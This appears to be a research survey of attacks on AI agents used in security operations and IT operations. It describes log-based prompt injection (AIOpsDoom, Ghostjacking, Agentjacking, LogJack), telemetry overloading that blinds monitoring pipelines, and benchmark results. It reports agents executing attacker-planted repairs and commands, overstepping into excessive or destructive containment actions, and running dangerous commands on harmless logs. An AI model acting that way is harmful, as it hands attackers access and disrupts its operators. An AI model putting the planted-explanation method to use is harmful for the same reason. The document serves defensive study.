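In a telemetry complexity attack, the malicious program behaves in a way that produces accurate records the defender's software can't process. *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (Gkritsis, Patsakis and Stergiopoulos, 2026) describes tests of such attacks, which the researchers first made public in November 2025. The attacker needs no special privileges and doesn't touch the sensors.

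Monitoring software collects everything a program does, because it can't know in advance what will matter, but the software that converts, stores and displays the records has fixed limits. MongoDB, a widely used database, rejects any document that is larger than 16 MB or has more than 100 levels of nesting. Many tools store a process inside the record of the process that started it. An attacker can exploit this with a program that starts a copy of itself, which starts another, and so on, until the nested record exceeds a limit and the database rejects it. The older trick of starting processes until the computer stops working would also stop the malware, so the attacker starts fewer, and the last process in the chain carries out the real attack.

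Gkritsis and colleagues define success through visibility, the share of malicious actions that reach the analyst:

visibility = (malicious actions shown to the analyst) / (all malicious actions)

The attack succeeds if visibility falls below the level the defender's policy requires and the malicious processes finish their work. The size of the record is roughly N × (α + k), where N is the number of processes, α is the fixed overhead of describing each one (typically 50 to 200 bytes in JSON), and k is the amount of detail the attacker attaches to each, for example through long commands. The attacker controls N and k, so they can exceed any fixed size limit. They can also exceed limits on nesting or event rate.

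These formulas predicted the failure points fairly well. Wazuh, a free tool that monitors an organisation's computers, has a queue that holds 16,384 events. Each process generated about seven events, so the queue was predicted to overflow at around 2,340 processes. It overflowed at about 3,000. The sandbox CAPEv2 failed at 100 levels of nesting, as predicted. Two other predictions also matched, but they are weaker evidence because the researchers took one of the numbers in each from the tests themselves.

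They tested 18 products, trying a range of chain lengths and three kinds of malicious action. These are the clearest failures.

| Tool | What it does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wazuh | Collects events from an organisation's computers | Kept running, but alerts disappeared above about 5,000 processes while the attacker's remote access still worked |
| Velociraptor | Collects forensic evidence from computers | The collection crashed, or the events arrived but were too large to display |
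| CAPEv2 | Sandbox | The database rejected the report, which then showed no behaviour or failed entirely |
| Triage | Commercial sandbox | The record broke off before the attack, and the file scored 1 out of 10, meaning benign |
| Cuckoo | Sandbox | Collected up to about 50 MB of data, but the final report was empty or froze the browser |

Gkritsis and colleagues count seven products that failed, but their list of results marks eight. Three of these are versions or installations of Cuckoo, and another is VirusTotal, which uses CAPEv2 as one of its sandboxes. Microsoft Defender, Kaspersky EDR, WatchGuard EDPR and Bitdefender's endpoint product resisted. These four tools block threats as they happen, and they stopped the program because rapid process creation looks like an attack. Their resistance therefore doesn't show that their pipelines could have handled the records. The remaining six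 products, all sandboxes, called the file benign or failed to detect it, but the researchers couldn't see inside them to check whether the records had broken anything. A sandbox can't easily stop the program as the four blocking tools did, because its purpose is to let the program run.

None of these tests involved a language model, but the same failure would affect a model that reads sandbox reports. Velociraptor, for example, supplied the evidence in Nakajima's injection experiment. A model given an empty report would probably conclude that the program did nothing. This is more dangerous than a refusal or a malformed reply, because the model returns a valid verdict and a system designed to fail closed would not detect a problem. A better model wouldn't help, because the evidence is lost before the prompt is created.

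Gkritsis and colleagues recommend splitting large records into pieces, saving partial results, marking every cut and storing separately any raw evidence that the main pipeline has rejected. They haven't built or tested these measures. Several vendors have patched or reconfigured their products, and Velociraptor's developers limited the number of entries in a process list. That limit prevents the crash by leaving entries out, so a model that reads the list needs to be told that it's incomplete.

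## Why reliability falls with complexity and how that helps the attacker

Models make more mistakes as a task gets longer or harder. Padded scripts and heavily disguised programs exploit this weakness, which also affects triage and incident response. The attacker writes much of the input, so they control much of its length and difficulty and can push the system towards the conditions in which it errs most. The system's accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore overstates how well it protects against someone trying to get past it.

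Suppose a scanner catches 98% of short malicious files and 50% of long ones. If 5% of the malicious files in its test set are long, its average detection rate is 95.6%. But it would catch only half the files from an attacker who makes them all long. In Cloudflare's test, the gap in detection rates between small and very large scripts was even wider.

Simple formulas show how much the attacker could gain. They assume that steps or attempts are independent, which is rarely quite true.

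### Long investigations

Suppose an investigation takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step spoils the result. Then:

chance of a correct investigation = r^n

With a per-step reliability of r = 0.99, the model gets a 10-step investigation right 90% of the time and a 100-step investigation right 37% of the time. To reach 90% at 100 steps, it would need r = 0.999. So if an attacker makes an investigation ten times as long, the model must make about a tenth as many errors per step to stay equally reliable.

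The formula underestimates reliability if errors cluster. If a model misunderstood one investigation in a hundred and got every step of it wrong, but got every step of the others right, r would still be 0.99, but 99% of investigations would be correct however long they were. The formula also underestimates reliability if the model can recover from errors, for example by rewriting a database query that returned an error. It overestimates reliability if r falls during an investigation, because the model has more to keep track of or because the attacker has made the later steps harder.

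### Repeated attempts and the risk of capture

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A 2% chance looks safe, but 50 attempts give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success.

This overstates the threat from an attacker who keeps sending the same text to the same target. If the 2% means that one company in fifty has a system that always accepts the text and the others never do, 50 attempts against one company have the same 2% chance of success as one attempt. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how far repeated attempts depend on each other. GPT-4o had ten tries at each question about simulated break-ins, and only the best try counted. Its average score rose from about 0.29 to 0.62. If each try had an independent 29% chance of full marks, the average would have reached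 0.97. Partial credit makes the comparison rough, but some questions were clearly much harder for the model than others, however often it tried.

An attacker can get around this by trying many companies instead of one. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, as happened with the refined pull requests used against code reviewers.

Attempts also carry a risk. Suppose each one succeeds with probability q, gets the attacker caught with probability d, or does neither, and the attacker continues until something happens. Then:

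chance of success before capture = q / (q + d)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (q) and an 8% chance of getting the attacker stopped (d), the attacker succeeds 20% of the time and makes ten attempts on average. If d is also 2%, the attacker succeeds 50% of the time. If d is zero, the attacker eventually succeeds.

Here d should count only detections that stop the attacker. Blocking a network address or deleting a package does little to stop an attacker who can return under another name, so the relevant d may be far lower than the detection rate. But d can also rise during a campaign, because once analysts find one payload, they can search their logs for similar text and watch for more.

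### Scores on security investigations

Wu and colleagues staged eight attacks, all modelled on real ones, in the cloud systems of a fictional ski company. The test has 589 questions, such as which account was involved in a suspicious mailbox rule, and an agent has to answer each one by querying 57 tables of logs and alerts. A correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer earns partial credit for any correct intermediate findings in it.

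Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. These scores include partial credit, so Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions fully correctly. Both models date from November 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

| Simulated attack | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.338 | 0.567 |
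| Backdoor installed by a document | 0.293 | 0.754 |
| Fileless attack (11 questions) | 0.364 | 0.764 |
| Human-operated intrusion | 0.273 | 0.491 |
| Phishing and theft of sign-in keys | 0.249 | 0.514 |
| Takeover of business email | 0.491 | 0.825 |
| Manipulation of financial software | 0.166 | 0.545 |
| Theft of network passwords | 0.315 | 0.664 |
| Average | 0.293 | 0.606 |

The average score doubled in 18 months, but the gap between the attacks that models handled best and worst stayed at about 0.33. Opus 4.5's worst score, 0.491, equals GPT-4o's best. An attacker who knew which kind of intrusion Opus 4.5 handled worst would face a model scoring 0.491, not its average of 0.606.

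Newer models also perform unevenly. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to a break-in after it has happened, Claude Opus 4.7's detection scores ranged from 0% to 100% across parts of the test. On the part where it scored 0%, four other Claude models did too, while GPT-5.5 scored 100%. A defender who relied only on one company's models could therefore have had a weakness there that was not visible in the average score.

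*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on malware analysis with 609 multiple-choice questions about sandbox reports, and they answered 23% to 34% correctly. On 588 questions about written threat reports, they scored 43% to 53% when given the pages as images, and 5 to 10 points higher with the text. These scores look worse than they are, because questions could have several correct options and the model had to choose all of them and no others. Guessing would have scored under 1% on the malware questions. The models all predate Claude 4 and GPT-5, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

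In the test closest to a SOC's daily work, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, then judged 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. It could search the SIEM before closing or escalating each alert. The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work, and even the best closed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

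None of these attackers planted text for the model or padded the evidence, so the scores measure ordinary mistakes. An attacker could exploit these mistakes without using either tactic.

### Length, irrelevant data and difficulty

The evidence that longer tasks cause more errors is mixed. Wu and colleagues counted the links on the path from a question's starting alert to its answer, and averaged the scores of all their models. The average score fell from 0.347 for questions with one link to 0.249 with three and 0.237 with five, but it was 0.328 for the 31 questions with seven. They suggest that the longest paths may have had shortcuts missing from their map of the incident.

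Deason and colleagues found no sign that report length affected the models' scores. Many of their sandbox reports approached or exceeded 128,000 tokens, and shortening them made little difference. The models' main difficulty was probably interpreting the evidence, not finding it.

Irrelevant data has a clearer effect. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 0.459 when given only the alert tables. Adding the raw logs, which contained everything the alert tables left out, lowered the score to 0.260, partly because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts. Extending the database from one incident to the full 44 days, about 40 times as many rows, lowered the score only to 0.248. The questions often mentioned a time, which helped the model limit its search. Volume seems to do less harm if the investigator can narrow the search, and an attacker who spreads activity over weeks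 would make that harder.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by having six model setups reconstruct attacks as an ordered series of actions, citing evidence for each action. Each attack came in a clean version with the core evidence, a noisy version with harmless or distracting activity added, and a raw version with a wider range of the original logs. The table shows the share of attack steps for which GPT-5.5 came across at least one piece of supporting evidence.

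| Length of attack | Clean | Noisy | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 steps | 100% | 92% | 83% |
| 6–15 steps | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| 16 or more steps | 94% | 85% | 72% |

Each row covers the same attacks, so the decline across it comes from the extra data. Comparisons down a column are less reliable because the long attacks came from different systems than most of the short ones, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating length as the cause.

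The best setup got 39.6% of the 849 steps fully right. Smaller models often found evidence but left it out of their answers, while larger ones more often used the evidence but put the steps in the wrong order. An attacker can exploit both problems by generating ordinary-looking activity, since each harmless record is one more thing for the model to find, discard or misplace.

More computation does not reliably fix this. When Liu and colleagues allowed GLM-5.2 more than 15 turns, it found more evidence, but its ordering became less stable, and at 25 turns it used 130,000 tokens on average instead of 93,000. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5 scored 56.2% with high reasoning effort and 37.5% with low, according to SC Media. But in *CTI-REALM* (2026), which tests how well models write detection rules, medium effort beat high effort in three successive versions of GPT-5. Capping computation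 therefore reduces accuracy on some tasks, but removing the cap may not help on others.

### Random errors and repeated errors

A model's errors can repeat every time or vary from run to run, and an attacker can exploit both. If a scanner misses a file at random, the attacker may get it through by sending it again. An attacker who finds a kind of file that the scanner always misses can use it every time, probably against every customer with the same scanner.

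Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind models produce. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that is consistent, and variance is the part that changes between runs. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, but not on security investigations.

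When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, random error made up a larger share of their total error. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but even among runs on the same question, those that were longer than usual were much less consistent, with similar accuracy. Larger models made fewer errors overall. Consistency improved with model size on easy questions but stayed flat or got worse on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

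These results suggest that an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get through by chance when the investigation is hard. They also suggest that the defender can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Suppose a scanner misses a malicious file 2% of the time, entirely at random. Taking a majority vote of three runs lowers the miss rate per attempt to about 0.12%, and the attacker's chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts falls from 64% to 6%. Voting does not help if the miss is systematic, because the scanner makes the same error on every run.

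GPT-4.1's triage mistakes look mostly systematic. A majority vote over three investigations wrongly closed 54.2% of the attack alerts, and Tsegai and colleagues' published totals imply about 52% for a single investigation of the same type. Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

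One cause was how the model treated searches that found nothing. Under a method that let each search result guide the next search, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. An empty result might mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched for the wrong thing. The shop's visitor could exploit this by sending the malicious request from an address they had never used before, so that a search for its earlier activity finds nothing. Records lost to an overloaded database would have the same effect.

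Changing the design helped far more than repetition. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only after it finds positive evidence that the alert is harmless or searches thoroughly enough. With the same model, it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other methods. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it could do worse on others. Still, the result shows that a large part of the original 40% was not a fixed limit of the model.

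### Whether newer models solve the problem

Newer models handle harder tasks. Scores on Wu and colleagues' benchmark doubled in 18 months. *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models* describes a SentinelLABS test in which models investigated Fast16, malware older than Stuxnet, in eight stages. New evidence kept contradicting the models' earlier conclusions. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all eight stages in three runs at different effort settings, while GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stalled.

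Model improvement can counter a fixed attack, because a task that defeats one model may be routine for its successor. It helps less against an attacker who can make the task harder again, as Elastic's researchers did within a week. How much of their advantage attackers keep depends on whether models improve faster than attackers can add difficulty, and no study here measured that. A defender also benefits only after switching to the newer model, and a scanner that checks thousands of files a day may run a cheaper one.

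### Whether complexity and probing give the attacker away

Only some kinds of very complex input look suspicious. Masses of reassuring comments and floods of new processes often revealed the attack, but ordinary library code did not. The noise in Liu and colleagues' test was also ordinary activity. So defenders can expect to catch crude overloading, but not padding that resembles legitimate software or traffic. An attacker who makes the model's search return nothing adds no complexity.

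In the formula for capture, d represents the traces that probing leaves. These should help a SOC more than a code reviewer, because the shop's visitor has to experiment on the live system, where every attempt stays in the logs. For an attacker who can practise on a private copy of a review tool, d is zero until the real attempt. None of the studies measured how often a SOC notices failed attempts to mislead its model. Without that number, the formula shows only that d has to be several times larger than q before probing becomes a bad bet.

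### Whether other detectors catch what the model misses

If a conventional detector and a model failed independently, their miss rates would multiply. A model that misses 40% of attacks and a detector that misses 10% would together miss 4%. In practice the two share some weaknesses, so they would miss more than 4%.

Tsegai and colleagues' results show how much errors can overlap when every method uses the same model. If the five methods had erred independently at their individual miss rates, all five would have missed about 9 of the 225 attack alerts. All five actually missed 26. Still, at least one method escalated the other 199, or 88%, compared with 60% for the best single method. Escalating every alert that any method flagged would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts.

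A conventional rule might share fewer failures with a model because it works differently. In this sample, two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither fired on harmless activity. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly more than the redesigned AI system caught. Nobody could have known this in advance, and on another network faulty software might trigger the same rules all day. But the result supports keeping conventional detection alongside the model and letting it escalate alerts that the model would close. This protects least where both depend on the same records, because an attacker who breaks the log pipeline cuts off the data to both.

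## Turning automated response against the defender

A wrong verdict helps an attacker only if they have an attack to hide. When the model is a response agent that can also act, planted text can make it cause an outage or open a new way in. The attacker needs no password, because the agent uses the access its operator gave it.

Many response agents start work only when an alert arrives, so an attacker who wants to steer one may raise an alert on purpose. Detection is therefore less of a drawback for this attacker than for one who wants malicious activity to be classified as benign.

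### Hijacked and excessive actions

In a hijacked action, the attacker chooses what the agent does by planting text that names the address to block or the program to install. In an excessive action, the attacker only provokes a response, and the agent chooses one more damaging than the evidence justifies. For example, if an intruder logs in to the shop with one stolen password, the agent might disable every account in the warehouse. Work there would stop even though the attacker planted no instructions.

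An attacker who wants an outage can either hijack the agent's actions or provoke it into overreacting. An attacker who wants access usually needs a hijacked action, because an agent following its own judgement has no reason to install the attacker's program. Defenders also need different checks for each. Software could refuse any action whose target came from attacker-written text, which would stop many hijacked actions. This check would not have protected the warehouse, because the agent took those account names from the shop's own records. Agents can also overreact with no attacker present, so researchers have to measure how they treat harmless input before attributing an overreaction to planted text.

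### How AIOpsDoom plants a harmful repair

The most detailed test of hijacking comes from IT operations, where AI agents diagnose and repair faults in an organisation's systems, a practice known as AIOps. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents AIOpsDoom, a tool that automates the whole attack. The attacker starts outside, with no account and no knowledge of the agent, its model or what the system records in its logs.

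The attacker first scans the public site to learn what software it runs, then picks a harmful repair that would suit it. In an example on SocialNet, a demonstration social network, the repair was to add a package source controlled by the attacker, from which the server would download software.

The attacker then has to get text into the logs. AIOpsDoom lists every part of the site that accepts input, then sends requests with the payload in each field it can change, including the user agent. It also requests pages that don't exist, since applications usually log a failed request along with its input. On SocialNet, 120 requests left 29 tainted records. One recorded an attempt to follow a nonexistent user, with the payload as the username.

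The payload combines a plausible cause for the errors with a recommendation to make the harmful repair. In the example, the attacker blamed the missing pages on a web server that could not handle the site's encryption settings, and advised upgrading the server from their own package source.

The failed requests also trigger the agent. In the tests, more than 100 errors within 60 seconds raised an alert, which started an investigation. If an agent runs on a schedule instead, the attacker plants the text and waits for the next run.

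In the example, the agent took six actions to collect evidence and found the payload on the fifth, when it opened the web server's log. It then reported the attacker's explanation as the root cause and the attacker's repair as the remedy. Once a person or an automated system applies that repair, the server installs software the attacker chose.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three demonstration applications, using two agent designs, two models and three kinds of harmful repair. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

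| What varied | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop, an online shop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions | 91% |
| | Flash, which adds supervision of the workflow | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a vulnerable version | 93% |
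| | Add a malicious package source | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another model judged the match, and Pasquini and colleagues found no errors in the 20 trials they checked by hand. The 90% therefore refers to proposed repairs, which a person could still reject in a system that requires approval.

The attack's success depended on what each application let an outsider write. In HotelReservation, an outsider could tamper only with traces of requested web addresses. Web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes, and the agent often ignored the garbled text. AstronomyShop produces far more records that an outsider cannot alter, and only 5.5% of the requests sent to it left a tainted record. The attack still worked 92% of the time there, so a few planted records among many can be enough.

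GPT-4.1 resisted more often than GPT-4o, apparently because it detected that the log entries looked broken and should not contain repair advice. GPT-4.1 with the Flash design still accepted the attacker's repair 82% of the time. When Pasquini and colleagues ran this combination on a schedule instead of in response to an alert, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs. The trend between the two models, both now old, suggests that newer ones would do better, but it is unclear by how much.

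The test favoured the attacker in that the applications had no real fault, so the agent had no evidence of one to weigh against the planted explanation. The only other explanation available to it was the true one, that somebody was flooding the site with bad requests.

### Why a false explanation beats an order

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ten standard injection phrases in place of the false explanation, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and requests to play a character without rules. Each phrase came with the same kind of harmful repair. They tried each one three times in the setting that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. In 54% of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures against whoever had sent it. In another 43% it ignored the text, and in the rest it ran out of steps.

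A false explanation works better on the agent than an order because it seems to help the agent finish its task, while an order asks it to abandon the task. The operator has told the agent to find a cause and a remedy, and a log entry can offer both. Pasquini and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system takes a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal but not the purpose behind it. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The explanations also got past most of the injection detectors the researchers tried. False explanations beat orders in triage too, but a triage model that accepts one only closes an alert.

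The agent then made the attacker's story more convincing. The SocialNet payload contained only the claim that the web server was too old for the site's settings, but the agent looked up the exact version installed and put it in its diagnosis. That detail was accurate, and an outsider could not easily have known it. An engineer who checked it against the server might reasonably trust the rest of the report. To discover the problem, they would have to trace the diagnosis back to the log entry and ask why a failed request contained repair advice.

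Pasquini and colleagues expect such details to help a harmful repair get past human reviewers and automated checks, but they did not test this on engineers. They also argue that the attack would transfer easily to SOC agents, but left that for later work. A security agent may be more likely to recognize the attack, since it is looking for attackers and a burst of malformed requests is a familiar sign of one, but it may also be able to take more dangerous actions.

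### Ghostjacking

At DEF CON 34 in August 2026, researchers from Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against misled agents, showed a similar attack, called Ghostjacking, on an agent reviewing security logs. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* and SC Media describe how it works.

The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall is certain to block. The request's user agent contains text that imitates a security scanner's report of a fault in the site's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers which computers handle a domain. The firewall blocks the request and logs the text. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the text for a real finding, changes the DNS records to point to the attacker's domain, and reports the issue as resolved. The attacker can now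 receive the company's web traffic and email. The attack worked in 9 of 10 runs against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The attack needs an agent that can both read the firewall's log and change the site's settings. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible setup, including six in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) reported a figure of half the Fortune 500. That figure appears to count every company that uses the platforms involved, since 42% use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. Most of them may never have given an agent both permissions.

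Tenet's other two cases involved agents that help developers, but the attacker's text again arrived through monitoring data. Websites that use the monitoring service Datadog often include a key in their public pages so that browsers can report errors. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys, and an attacker can use one to plant a fake urgent alert. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, it read the alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

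Sentry, which collects error reports from applications, also uses public keys. The attacker planted a fake error report with a "resolution". Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analysed the report and returned the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent that consulted Seer then ran the malicious package. The coding agent received the fix as a trusted tool's analysis, which removed the best clue that it came from a stranger.

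In June, Tenet had demonstrated a simpler version of the attack that did not go through Seer. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, it worked in 85% of controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the agents ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore untrusted data. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that, outside those controlled tests, assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code.

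The companies involved see little they can fix. Sentry acknowledged the June attack and added a filter for one string, but declined to address the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Tenet reported the later attacks to all three companies in June. It said that they had fixed what they could before the talk and accept that they cannot close the underlying gap at their end. Neither SC Media nor SecurityWeek quoted a reply from Cloudflare or Datadog. Google responded similarly when Harsh Shah, who built *LogJack*, reported that one of its filters had missed every payload, saying that bypasses of its AI guardrails were outside the scope of its reward programme.

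The platforms have a point, because a firewall that rewrote blocked requests before logging them would destroy evidence, and the customer decides what an agent may do with the log. Cloudflare's own managed security service uses agents more cautiously than the setup that Tenet attacked. Its agents analyse alerts and give recommendations to human analysts (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Security tools that carry out the attack

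Nguyen tested a detection-and-response system that turned a model's decisions into firewall rules with no human in between. The attacker had no access to the security operations centre and could only generate activity on a monitored computer. In three of eight attack scenarios, the system carried out a harmful action. In one of the three, it caused an outage by blocking the network gateway, the device that connects a network to other networks. Nguyen calls this "actuator hijacking", after the component that carries out decisions.

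None of the eight scenarios succeeded against a defence that takes the targets of actions only from trusted fields. The test used one model and one deployment, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample, three successes in eight would be consistent with a true success rate from about 9% to 76%, and none in eight with a rate as high as 37%. The more useful finding is that the attack worked on a real, running system.

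Nakajima went further with the forensic agent that investigates computers through Velociraptor. Text planted in a scheduled task could make this agent report a clean machine. But Velociraptor can also run commands with high privileges on the computers it monitors, and Nakajima exploited this by planting a payload in the same place. The payload asked the agent to open a text file as part of the investigation. The file contained the attacker's next instructions, so the agent received them as the result of its own action. The agent eventually started a program that gave the attacker remote control with Velociraptor's privileges.

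In another demonstration, the agent listed the other computers connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux, and started a remote-control program there too. Another version sent sensitive data to the attacker through a Velociraptor feature that normally passes material to an AI service. Nakajima found that the request had to look like part of the investigation. The model was more likely to treat a direct instruction to run the attacker's program as a possible injection.

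The attacker in these demonstrations already controls one Windows computer and gains higher privileges on it and access to others. Nakajima gives no success rates for these demonstrations, since the 800 trials covered only the attack that hides evidence. They also assume an agent with administrator access and would fail under the more limited role that most investigations need, although hiding evidence would still work.

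Security testers face the same risk when their agents visit a hostile server. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, a framework for agents that look for and exploit weaknesses in other systems. Their web server returned a page labeled as vulnerable, with an encoded command that would supposedly exploit the flaw. The agent reported the vulnerability to its user, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, but the researchers intercepted it before it ran.

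Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 succeeded, taking about 20 seconds on average. As with the false diagnosis in AIOpsDoom, the planted text matched what the agent had been told to find. The attacks succeeded even though CAI had labeled the server's reply with an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the label led the model to trust the content, though they did not test the same attack without the label.

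None of the 140 attempts succeeded after several layers of protection were added. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and some of the protections look for the specific patterns that these attacks used. An attacker who knew the protections would avoid those patterns.

### Whose choice was the action?

Most of these experiments measure only whether the attacker succeeded. LogJack, which planted payloads in cloud logs, also recorded what agents did on their own initiative. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. The table shows results for agents told to investigate and fix problems. Hijacked commands match the planted one word for word. The next column adds dangerous commands that the agent composed or altered, and the last covers 50 runs per model on logs with no planted text.

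| Model | Hijacked command | Any dangerous command | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19% of the trials with planted text and in none without it. The planted text probably triggered those commands without determining what they were. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on malicious ones, and Llama 3.3 did so on nearly half of the harmless logs, so giving either model these powers would be a problem even without an attacker.

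Recognising an attack did not reliably prevent a bad action. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and Opus 4.6 in 80%, yet both issued dangerous commands in more than 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro once noticed that a command would send data to a suspicious address, removed the address and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. The word-for-word measure does not count this as a hijack, although the attacker chose most of the action. The count of dangerous commands is also imperfect because it relies on text patterns that Shah did not validate.

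Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 160 attempts in LogJack, but 9 of 10 succeeded in Tenet's Ghostjacking test. Both results can be right because the tests differed. LogJack used 32 fixed payloads that nobody had adapted to the model, while Tenet repeated one attack that it had already chosen to present. Tenet also tested Claude Code, a complete product with its own instructions and tools, rather than a bare model in a test program. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session write attacks against another, using each refusal to find wording the target would accept, until the target ran the attack. An attacker who can practise privately on the same product should therefore expect a success rate closer to Tenet's than to LogJack's.

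Telling agents to investigate and report, but not to carry out any fixes, cut the hijack rate to 30% for Llama 3.3 and below 2% for every other model. It also ended the dangerous commands on harmless logs. This seems to work better than telling agents to ignore untrusted data, which failed in Tenet's June tests, possibly because an agent can follow a ban on acting without working out which text to trust. But the ban also removes the automated response the agent was there to provide.

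### How readily agents overreact

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tests whether an agent authorized to contain an attack chooses the right targets. It simulates an intrusion that starts with a phishing email and continues through stolen credentials and movement between computers to data theft. The attacker, also a language model, keeps advancing while the agent investigates. The agent can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. It has 15 steps, and every scenario includes planted text.

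Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Contained something | Contained something wrongly | Wrong, out of episodes with any containment | Average step of first containment | Obeyed contextual injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 | 25% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 | 15% |
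| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 | 20% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they usually contained something harmless as well. They took about four wrong containment actions for every ten correct ones. Only 38% to 54% of containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target. An attacker could exploit these errors without planting any text for the agent to read. If an agent wrongly contained something in 45% of incidents, and the errors were independent, three low-effort phishing attempts would have an 83% chance of causing at least one disruption.

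Barnes concludes that Sonnet 4.5 is better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made wrong containments in far fewer episodes. Much of the gap in wrong containments comes from Sonnet 4.5 acting less often. In episodes where a model contained anything, the chance that it contained something harmless was between 70% and 83% for all four models. With 40 episodes per model, the differences within that range could easily be chance.

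The planted text came in three forms. Contextual injections, written to suit the incident, hijacked the agent in 15% to 25% of cases, making it act on a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious overrides did so in 0% to 7% of cases, and complex or multilingual payloads in 0% to 10%. The agent's other wrong containments look excessive, but OpenSec has no version of the scenarios without planted text, so it is unclear how many of them the attacker provoked.

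The scoring takes points from an agent for a wrong containment but none for letting the intruder continue, even though every episode contains a real intrusion. Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 37.5% of its episodes, which looks like restraint but would be a serious failure for a company losing its data. The penalties for wrong actions are also small and capped. DeepSeek 3.2 got the highest total score despite wrong containments in 65% of episodes, and Sonnet 4.5, with the fewest, got the lowest. Barnes warns against using the total to decide whether to deploy a model. The score also treats isolating a spare laptop the same as isolating the server that takes the shop's payments, although the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

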